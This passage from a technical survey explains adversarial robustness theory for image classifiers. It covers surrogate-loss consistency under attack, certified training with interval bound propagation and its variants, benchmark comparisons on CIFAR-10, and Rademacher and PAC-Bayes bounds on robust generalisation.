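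A non-convex loss can still fail the condition. When both labels are equally likely, the sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(\alpha)$ has an average of 1 at every score, which is no lower than its value at zero, so it fails. A sigmoid shifted to the right, $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$, satisfies the condition.

The proof replaces the attacker's separate moves with one pair of shifted class distributions, in which no input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. A nearly optimal score function must also be nearly optimal for the ordinary surrogate loss on this shifted pair. Under the strict inequality, its scores on almost all the shifted data are bounded away from zero, so a change of sign would make more than a small difference to the loss.

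For the $\rho$-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also obtain a rate:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{rob}}^*\le R_{\varphi_\rho}^{\varepsilon}(f)-R_{\varphi_\rho}^{\varepsilon,*},$$

where $R_{\varphi_\rho}^{\varepsilon}$ is the average worst-case loss and the stars mark the lowest possible values. The proof takes two lines. The lowest worst-case loss equals the lowest robust risk, and the loss is never below the error count. If the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, so is the robust risk.

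The $\rho$-margin loss is hard to train with because it is flat wherever the prediction is wrong. A misclassified example therefore has no influence on the weights, as with the error count.

### When a convex loss is good enough

The counterexample needs two identical classes inside one perturbation set. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. This result uses the definition of uniqueness developed in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), which represents a classifier by the region where it predicts "+". Two optimal regions count as the same if every region between their intersection and their union is also optimal,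 so that any labelling of the points on which they disagree is optimal too.

Two equally likely Gaussian classes on a line, with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and +1, show the transition. For $\varepsilon<1$, the threshold at 0 is the essentially unique optimum, and its robust risk at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is about 0.31. At $\varepsilon=1.5$ the same threshold has a robust risk of 0.69, while always predicting "+" and always predicting "−" each have 0.5. A "+" region between theirs, such as the half-line to the right of 0, is worse, so the optimum is no longer essentially unique, and convex losses become inconsistent. In general the transition occurs when the radius reaches half the distance between the means.

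For two Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique at every radius. But Frank also cites a distribution whose ordinary optimal classifier is unique but whose robust one is not unique at any positive radius. No general method exists for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension, so this condition cannot yet establish whether a low surrogate loss guarantees a low robust risk for images.

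### How fast does the robust risk fall?

Consistency concerns a limit that training never reaches. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives convergence rates for convex losses. In the simplest case, some classifier has a robust risk of zero, as when the classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Any classifier's robust risk is then at most its average worst-case loss divided by $\varphi(0)$.

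Otherwise the rate depends on how ambiguous the labels are after the optimal attack. Let $\eta^*$ be the probability of "+" at a point of the attacked data, and suppose that $|\eta^*-1/2|\ge a$ everywhere. Then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{rob}}^*\le\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_\varphi^\varepsilon(f)-R_\varphi^{\varepsilon,*}}{\varphi(0)-H(1/2-a)},$$

where $H$ is, as before, the smallest expected loss at a given label probability. The first factor is about 2.62. For base-2 logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, $H$ is the entropy of the label in bits. The following factors multiply the excess loss:

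| Probability of the likelier label, at least | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.60 | 13.1 | 90 |
| 0.51 | 131 | about 9,000 |

Suppose the inputs fill two intervals more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the label is "+" with probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right. The attacker cannot make the labels more ambiguous, so the first row applies. A logistic loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees a robust risk within 0.14 of the optimum of 0.25. In other data the attacker can push the two classes together, so inputs with a clear majority label before the attack may not have one afterwards.

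If the optimal classifier is essentially unique but some attacked points have labels arbitrarily close to a coin flip, Frank proves a weaker bound. For small excess losses it reads

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{rob}}^*\le 6\Big(u+\min\big\{1,\sqrt{-2e\,G(u)\ln 2G(u)}\big\}\Big),$$

with $u=\psi^{-1}(\text{excess loss}/6)$. Here $G(u)$ is the share of the attacked data with $|\eta^*-1/2|\le u$, or the smallest concave function above that share. The bound goes to zero with the excess loss, but very slowly.

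For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart and $\varepsilon=0.2$, Frank's estimate gives $G(u)\le16u$. The bound then drops below 1 only when the excess hinge loss is under about 0.0003, or the excess logistic loss is under about $10^{-8}$. No training run gets that close to a minimum. Frank suspects that the factor of 6 inside $u$ is an artefact of the proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

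### Guarantees for a limited set of functions

All these results let the defender use any function, but a network with a fixed architecture can represent only a limited set $\mathcal H$ of functions. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound compares the classifier with the best one in $\mathcal H$. It bounds the excess target risk by a function of the excess surrogate loss, after adding a minimisability gap to each. For each loss, this gap is the difference between the lowest average loss of any single function in $\mathcal H$ and the average obtained by choosing the best function in $\mathcal H$ separately at each input.

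Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives such bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, including some under attack for the $\rho$-margin loss. For most of the function sets that people use, no useful bound exists for worst-case convex losses or the worst-case sigmoid loss, so convex losses usually still lack a guarantee when the functions are restricted.

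Zhong also describes an earlier attempt that used calibration, which checks a loss one input at a time. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed that convex losses are not calibrated for linear models under attack and proposed non-convex alternatives. Awasthi and colleagues then pointed out that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for consistency under attack. The two properties are equivalent in ordinary classification with unrestricted functions, but under attack the loss at one input also depends on the scores at nearby inputs.

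Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, turned this theory into a training method. They add a smooth term to losses of the cross-entropy family, prove $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds for the resulting losses and minimise them with a regulariser. According to Zhong, the method beat a strong version of TRADES in both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in every setting they tried, with results averaged over three runs. The added term and the regulariser changed along with the guarantee, so the comparison does not show that consistency caused the gain.

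### What follows for networks trained with cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so it has no consistency guarantee that holds for all data. The non-zero-sum formulation does not change this, because with two classes the point with the largest score difference also has the highest cross-entropy. BETA-AT with an exact search therefore minimises the same objective as ordinary adversarial training and fails on the same counterexample.

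However, under the usual assumption that the true label is constant within every perturbation set, a classifier that returns the true label never makes a robust error, so the lowest robust risk is zero. If this classifier gives the true class a score of $c$ and every other class a score of 0, its worst-case base-2 cross-entropy is $\log_2(1+(K-1)e^{-c})$, which is about 0.0006 for ten classes and $c=10$ and tends to zero as $c$ grows. Minimising the exact worst-case loss therefore drives the robust risk to zero for any number of classes.

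Under this assumption, inconsistency cannot explain why networks remain fragile. On average, the CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench misclassify at least 46.6% of test images under attack, so their average worst-case base-2 cross-entropy is at least 0.466, far from the minimum of zero. The cause must be the limited sample, the network's architecture or the optimisation. Inconsistency would matter more if many images were ambiguous after an attack, for instance at larger radii or with noisy labels.

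## What happens when training minimises a guaranteed upper bound?

Certified training replaces the attack in adversarial training with a calculation. For each training input, it computes a number that the worst-case loss over the perturbation set cannot exceed, and then adjusts the weights to lower that number. PGD gives only a lower bound on the same loss, so

$$\text{attack loss}\;\le\;\text{worst-case loss}\;\le\;\text{certified loss}.$$

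*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows the danger of relying on the left side. On one image of a handwritten eight, 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts found no error, but an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that the network classified as a two. Certified training avoids this problem but considerably lowers clean accuracy.

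### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses the output of every neuron in an interval. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$, each input coordinate $x_j$ lies between $x_j-\varepsilon$ and $x_j+\varepsilon$. IBP carries these intervals through the network one layer at a time.

An affine layer computes $Wz+b$. If its inputs have interval midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

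$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The half-widths add up because IBP lets every input move to whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest. In the first layer, a neuron with weights $w$ has half-width $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the dual-norm term from the linear classifier.

The ReLU activation $\max\{a,0\}$ never decreases as $a$ grows, so it turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max\{l,0\},\max\{u,0\}]$. At the last layer, IBP takes the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for every other class. The cross-entropy at these scores is the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues tighten it slightly by bounding the differences between scores instead of each score separately.

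Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and a single score:

$$h_1=\max\{x_1+x_2,0\},\qquad h_2=\max\{x_1-x_2,0\},\qquad f=h_1-h_2 .$$

At $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with label $+1$, the hidden neurons output 1.5 and 0.5, and the margin is 1. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The inputs lie in $[0.7,\,1.3]$ and $[0.2,\,0.8]$.
2. The sums before the ReLU have midpoints 1.5 and 0.5 and half-widths of 0.6, so they lie in $[0.9,\,2.1]$ and $[-0.1,\,1.1]$.
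3. After the ReLU, the intervals are $[0.9,\,2.1]$ and $[0,\,1.1]$.
4. The lowest possible score is $0.9-1.1=-0.2$.

IBP therefore cannot rule out an error, and its upper bound on the hinge loss is 1.2. The true lowest margin is 0.4, so no allowed perturbation causes an error, and the true worst-case hinge loss is 0.6. The IBP bound is loose because it combines the lowest value of $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.7$, with the highest value of $h_2$, which requires $x_1=1.3$, and these cannot occur together. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the margin (the true minimum is 0.8), which proves that the network is robust at this input.

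In a large untrained network, the intervals are far too wide at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues therefore start at $\varepsilon=0$ and slowly raise the radius, while minimising

$$\kappa\cdot\text{clean loss}+(1-\kappa)\cdot\text{certified loss}.$$

$\kappa$ decreases from 1 to 1/2 during training. Since the clean loss is never negative, twice the final objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

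IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD, and two minutes with a more elaborate certified method by Wong and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues lowered the best published upper bound on the robust error rate of a single network from 78.22% to 67.96%.

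### What the certificate covers

The certified loss bounds the worst-case loss only at the inputs checked, and only for the chosen norm and radius. A low certified loss on the training set does not guarantee a low loss on new images, because training fitted the weights to those examples. To bound the robust risk on new data, one can certify separate test images and add a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 independent test images not used in training or tuning, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If 40% of these images lack a certificate, the robust risk is at most 41.2% at that confidence level.

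Researchers usually certify the finished network with a stronger and slower program than the one used in training. This program splits the perturbation set into cases and, given unlimited time, would determine for each image whether the network is robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that it proves robust within its time limit.

### What linear relaxations add

A hidden neuron is unstable if its interval before the ReLU contains both negative and positive values, $l<0<u$. The interval after the ReLU does not record how the neuron's output depends on the input. Linear relaxations preserve part of this dependence by enclosing the output between two straight lines:

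$$\lambda a\;\le\;\max\{a,0\}\;\le\;\lambda(a-l),\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l}.$$

Wong and Kolter's method uses these two parallel lines. CROWN, a later method, keeps the upper line but takes the lower line to be 0 if $-l\ge u$ and $a$ otherwise. Stable neurons need no relaxation, because the ReLU either passes their input through unchanged or outputs 0.

Substituting these lines backwards through the layers produces a linear function of the input that bounds the score. The dual norm then gives this function's minimum over the perturbation set.

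In the example at $\varepsilon=0.3$, only the second neuron is unstable, with $l=-0.1$, $u=1.1$ and $\lambda\approx0.917$. Its upper line gives

$$f\ge(x_1+x_2)-0.917\,(x_1-x_2+0.1)\approx 0.083\,x_1+1.917\,x_2-0.092 .$$

The two neurons now share the same $x_1$, so most of its effect cancels. The minimum is 0.35, at $x=(0.7,\,0.2)$.

| Radius ε | Lowest margin by IBP | By linear relaxation | True lowest margin |
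|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN give the same result here because they use the same upper line. In a deep network, both need much more computation than IBP. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final scores.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that a tighter bound is usually not a better training objective, although it should be. They measured each relaxation's tightness by using it to certify one ordinarily trained MNIST network at many radii and computing the area under the curve of certified accuracy. They then trained new networks with each relaxation.

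| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The second relaxation, hBox, uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact linear expressions for the rest. IBP is the loosest relaxation, but training with it produced the best network in both columns. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, IBP did worse than another method only once, trailing CROWN-IBP by 0.7 points. The networks were small. Jovanović and colleagues certified each one with the relaxation used to train it, so a stronger verifier might change the gaps.

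hBox is a strictly tighter relaxation than IBP, yet training with it gives lower certified accuracy. The cause must lie in the optimisation. For any fixed weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least as many inputs, so a perfect optimiser would reach at least as high a certified accuracy with it as with the looser one.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that some bounds are discontinuous functions of the weights. Consider an input $x$ in $[-1,1]$, a single weight $w$ and the output $\max\{x+w,0\}+1$. For $w$ between −1 and 0, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line, so its lower bound on the output is 1. As soon as $w$ exceeds 0, CROWN uses the line $x+w$ instead, and the bound drops to $w$, which is nearly 0. The true minimum and the IBP bound are both 1 on either side of the jump. Gradient descent cannot take such a drop into account, because the gradient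 before the jump contains no information about the value after it.

The second explanation is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the first-layer weights. IBP and hBox bounds are piecewise linear in these weights. In CROWN, CROWN-IBP and Wong and Kolter's method, the slope $\lambda$ is a ratio of bounds, and later layers combine many of these ratios. With three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the CROWN bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, and the CROWN-IBP bound of degree up to 20,100. These are worst-case limits, but bounds this complicated may have many local optima where training can get stuck. Wong and Kolter's bound is equally sensitive. It is also continuous, so discontinuity alone cannot explain its poor results.

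Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP to isolate the effect of discontinuity. One version widened all intervals before each ReLU layer by a constant. Another widened them by an amount that never exceeded the constant but jumped as the weights changed. With few jumps, the second version reached 78.3% certified accuracy on MNIST, compared with 73.4% for the first, so tightness helped. With 300 times as many jumps, its accuracy fell to 24.9%. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but removing one defect often introduced another, and no repaired version beat IBP.

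### How the bound regularises weights and activations

IBP also benefits from the network's ability to adapt to the bound. If every hidden neuron of a two-layer network is active throughout the perturbation set, the score is linear there. Let $W$ be the first-layer weights and $c$ the output weights. The true worst case and the IBP bound then lower the margin by

$$\varepsilon\,\|cW\|_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\,\big\|\,|c|\,|W|\,\big\|_1 .$$

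Minimising the IBP loss thus penalises the total absolute weight of all paths from the input to the output. This penalty is inside the loss, as with the dual norm of a linear classifier. In the two-neuron example, the true norm is 2 and the IBP norm is 4, because the effects of $x_1$ along the two paths cancel in the true norm but add up in the IBP norm.

Training can reduce the IBP norm by shrinking the weights or by avoiding such cancellation. Replacing the first neuron with $\max\{2x_2,0\}$ and removing the second leaves the score near $x$ unchanged. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, IBP then gives the true lowest margin, 0.4.

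*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this effect by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. The tightness is 0.5 in the original example at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1 after the change. With 100 active neurons and weights of $+1$ or $-1$ chosen at random, it would be about 0.08. IBP training raises the tightness, and raises it more when the propagated intervals are larger. Wider networks improved the results of the best methods, but deeper networks did not.

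The network Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows how far this adaptation can go. IBP alone gave an upper bound of 68.44% on its robust error rate, and an exact solver that needed far more computation lowered this only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the two bounds were 55.88% and 49.98%, so IBP remained noticeably loose.

IBP training also tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that stays off throughout the perturbation set outputs exactly 0 and adds no width to later intervals. It also reduces the number of unstable neurons, which makes certification easier because a verifier has fewer cases to check. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling perturbed inputs. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, an IBP network had about a third as many as a network trained with EDAC, an advanced adversarial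 training method.

Too much regularisation prevents the network from fitting the data. Mao and colleagues found that the methods with lower propagation tightness had higher certified accuracy at small radii. At large radii the relation was unclear, and carelessly reducing regularisation could hurt performance.

### Mixing an attack with a certificate

Newer methods weaken the regularisation by giving up the strict upper bound. The final guarantee still holds because it comes from certifying the finished network. The training loss only needs to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

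Müller and colleagues introduced SABR in *Certified Training* (2022). It propagates a small box of radius $\tau<\varepsilon$ instead of the whole perturbation set. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) writes its loss as

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon-\tau)}\ell_{\text{IBP}}(x',y,\tau).$$

If the maximisation were exact, this would still be an upper bound, because the small boxes together cover the whole perturbation set. SABR loses the guarantee because it uses PGD to choose a single box, which may miss the worst case.

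In the two-neuron example at $\varepsilon=0.3$, let $\tau=0.1$. An attack of radius 0.2 moves $x_2$ to 0.3, where the margin is 0.6. The true lowest margin is 0.4. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the small box around this point, compared with −0.2 on the full set, because it accumulates less error through the layers when the box is smaller.

De Palma and colleagues, in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), take weighted averages instead. Their MTL-IBP loss is

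$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

A related loss, CC-IBP, averages the score differences before applying the cross-entropy. Such losses are called expressive because varying $\alpha$ moves them continuously from the attack loss to the certified loss. The true worst-case loss lies between the two, so some value of $\alpha$ makes the training loss equal to it, but that value is unknown and differs between inputs. Dividing the MTL-IBP loss by $\alpha$ restores an upper bound, although at $\alpha=0.01$ this bound is a hundred times the training loss.

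Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured the effect of $\alpha$ for AD-CERT, their mixed loss. Its attack term trains the network to give attacked inputs the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 steadily raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the IBP term became too weak to keep the network certifiable.

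### Clean, certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture and tuned each one systematically. The last row of the table shows the results of Melis and colleagues, who used the same architecture and built on the same code. STAPS combines SABR's small boxes with a split network, using IBP for the first part and PGD for the second.

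| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| EDAC | 89.18% | about 0% | 72.42% | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% |
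| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 51.49% | 35.11% | 35.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |

For the adversarially trained networks, "about 0%" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The networks may still be robust on many images. At 2/255, we know only that the PGD network's robust risk on the test set is at least 27.6%. The MTL-IBP network is slightly less accurate under attack, but its robust risk is known to lie between 32.3% and 35.6%.

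Giving up the strict bound helps greatly at 2/255, where MTL-IBP beats IBP by 8.4 points in certified accuracy and 11.3 points in clean accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy still rises by 5.8 points, but certified accuracy rises by only 0.13 points, or 13 test images. Earlier papers had reported a certified accuracy gain of 0.47 points, which shrank once IBP was tuned as carefully as MTL-IBP.

AD-CERT's lead is also small. CC-DIST, an earlier method that imitates a teacher's internal features, has published certified accuracies of 64.60% at 2/255 and 35.52% at 8/255, and its clean accuracy at 2/255 is about two points higher than AD-CERT's. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and settings, it reached only 59.80% at 2/255, though they acknowledge better tuning might narrow the gap. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in their comparison, at 40.39%.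 Its architecture has no ReLUs and is designed so that the output can never change by more than the input does.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that a single result per method is misleading because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically for the best combinations of the two. At radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved to 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, while SABR reached 80.15% and 64.44%. At radius 8/255, a retuned IBP network reached 50.98% and 35.35%, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% for MTL-IBP. They conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled.

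They also found that researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images, and they did the same in their main experiments to allow comparison. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy were always worse. Certificates for individual test images remain valid after tuning on the test set, but the 1.2-point margin no longer accounts for the difference between the test set and new data.

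## Do finite-sample bounds account for the gap between training and test robustness?

Adversarial training can bring the robust risk close to zero on the training images but leave it above one half on new images. This difference is the robust generalisation gap. Learning theory gives upper bounds on the gap that depend on the number of training examples, the attack radius and the size of the weights. These bounds include some of the factors that affect the gap, but for real networks they are many orders of magnitude too large, and they don't predict how much more data or a larger network helps.

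### Complexity as the ability to fit noise

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives a typical example of the gap. A ResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 classifies about 96% of attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. The training figure overestimates robustness on new images because training fits the weights to the training images. A valid bound must therefore hold for every function that training could have produced.

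Rademacher complexity measures how large that set of functions effectively is. Take $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and toss a fair coin for each to get a sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$. Then find the function in the set $\mathcal H$ whose values agree best with the signs, and average over the coin tosses:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(z_i)\Big].$$

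The complexity is 0 for a set with a single function, because the signs cancel on average, and 1 for a set that can produce any pattern of $+1$ and $-1$. In the second case, the set's fit to the training data is no evidence about new data.

For losses between 0 and 1, a classical theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every function in the set satisfies

$$\text{risk}\;\le\;\text{average training loss}+2\,\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

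With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only 0.018. The theorem also covers adversarial training, because the worst-case loss over a perturbation set is a function of the example. To apply it, we still need to find the complexity of the worst-case losses.

### The extra term for a linear classifier

Consider linear scores $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_p\le W$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the worst margin is $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, the complexity of the worst-case losses is at most that of the worst margins, which is

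$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\Big(w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_i y_i x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)\Big].$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can treat the two parts separately. The first part gives the complexity without an attacker. In the second part, the best choice is $w=0$ when the signs add up to a positive number, and this contributes nothing. When they add up to a negative number, the best choice is the $w$ with the largest $\ell_1$ norm. A negative sum contributes half of the average of $|\sum_i\sigma_i|$, and that average is at most $\sqrt n$. The attack therefore adds at most

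$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}\max_{\|w\|_p\le W}\|w\|_1=\frac{\varepsilon\,W\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{2\sqrt n},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. The dimension appears because a vector with $d$ equal coordinates has an $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt d$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. If the constraint is already on the $\ell_1$ norm, then $p=1$ and the factor is 1.

Khim and Loh obtained the same term. Yin and colleagues have a constant twice as large, but they also prove that the complexity under attack is at least the natural complexity and at least a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon Wd^{1-1/p}/\sqrt n$.

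For CIFAR-10, $d=3{,}072$ and $n=50{,}000$. Suppose that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that each image has a root mean square value of 0.5, and that $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $W=1$. The contributions to the risk bound are then at most:

| Contribution | ℓ2 norm of w at most 1 | ℓ1 norm of w at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural complexity | 0.248 | 0.037 |
| Attack | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Confidence term | 0.018 | 0.018 |

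Under the $\ell_2$ constraint, the attack adds only 3% to the natural term. The natural term doesn't depend explicitly on the dimension, but it contains the $\ell_2$ norm of the images, which also grows as $\sqrt d$ if typical pixel values stay the same. For images, the attack term is small for the same reason that the perturbation is small. This term can't by itself explain a gap of 49 points.

The advantage of the $\ell_1$ constraint also depends on the data. If a good classifier needs only a few pixels, its $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms are similar and the right-hand column applies. If it has to weight all 3,072 pixels equally and has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, its $\ell_1$ norm is 55, so the constraint must allow $W=55$ and the attack term returns to 0.008.

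Yin and colleagues tested both predictions with linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 MNIST images. The robust gap shrank as they raised the weight on an $\ell_1$ penalty, and a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST behaved the same way. They also resized the images from 784 pixels to 196 and 3,136, and the gap grew with the number of pixels.

The second experiment enlarged the images by replacing each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$, to keep the $\ell_2$ norm of each image constant. The attacker's radius stayed the same, so the attack became twice as strong relative to the pixel values. If all four pixels had been given the value $a$, a classifier could have divided each weight by four and kept the same scores and the same $\ell_1$ norm, so the additional pixels would have given the attacker no advantage.

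The VC dimension, another measure of complexity, is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Cullina and colleagues showed that for linear classifiers it does not increase under attack. Yin and colleagues point out that the VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on norms and often gives tighter bounds.

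### Replacing the network with a more pessimistic one

The worst-case margin of a neural network has no closed-form formula. Khim and Loh therefore transform the function $f$ into another function whose ordinary loss is at least the worst-case loss of $f$. Ordinary generalisation theory then applies to the transformed function. For a linear classifier, the transformation subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ from the margin, and the two losses are equal.

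The finite-sample bound for a network uses the tree transformation, which allows a separate perturbation for each path. In the earlier two-neuron network at $\varepsilon=0.3$, this transformation gives a lower bound of $-0.2$ on the margin, the same as interval bound propagation, while the true lowest margin is 0.4.

The resulting complexity term contains a product of norms over the layers and grows with the square root of the depth, but it does not depend explicitly on the width. The bound uses the training loss of the transformed network, which is usually very high for networks trained with PGD, as their failure to obtain certificates suggests. The result is a valid bound on the robust risk, but it does not bound the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images.

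### A bound for deep networks

In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) bound the complexity of the actual worst-case losses. They use the covering number, which is the number of networks needed to approximate every network in the set to within a given error. Two networks with similar weights have similar losses on the same input, but under attack each network has its own worst input, so the comparison is less direct.

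Their solution is to compare both networks at a single point. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the losses of the two networks as functions of the input, with worst inputs $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$, and suppose that $h_1(x_1^*)\ge h_2(x_2^*)$. Since $x_2^*$ is the worst input for the second network, $h_2(x_2^*)\ge h_2(x_1^*)$. Therefore

$$0\le h_1(x_1^*)-h_2(x_2^*)\le h_1(x_1^*)-h_2(x_1^*).$$

The worst-case losses of two functions differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at $x_1^*$, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. The argument needs no formula for the attack. For scores $wx$ with $|w|\le1$ and $|x|\le1$, approximating every function to within 0.1 takes about 10 functions without an attack and about 11 with an attack of size $\varepsilon=0.1$.

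In a deep network there is a second obstacle. Standard proofs work through the layers one at a time and treat the input to each layer as fixed, but the attacked input depends on all the layers together. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover the set of possible weights instead of the set of possible layer outputs. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack and ReLU activations, the complexity is then at most

$$\frac{48}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\sqrt d\,(B+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{\ln(3l)\sum_{j=1}^{l}h_jh_{j-1}}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j .$$

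Here $B$ is the largest pixel value, $l$ is the number of layers, and $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$, so the sum is the number of weights. $M_j$ is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $j$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In the bound on the robust risk, a training example counts as an error if its worst margin is at most $\gamma$.

For a small CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the complexity bound is about 25,000 even if the product of the norms divided by $\gamma$ is only 1, although a risk cannot exceed 1. Since the bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, reducing its contribution to the risk to 1 would take about $10^{14}$ training images. Without the attack, the same formula gives about 24,000, so the attack again accounts for only 3% of the bound.

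The product of norms is very large for real networks. Xiao and colleagues report bounds above $10^9$ on CIFAR-10 for VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers. They consider this the main limitation of norm-based bounds, with or without an attacker. Their lower bound contains the same product, so for this set of networks a better proof could remove at most the dependence on width and depth.

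### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds measure how much information the training data have put into the weights. We choose a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data, and a distribution $Q$ around the trained weights afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average risk of networks drawn from $Q$ exceeds their average training loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

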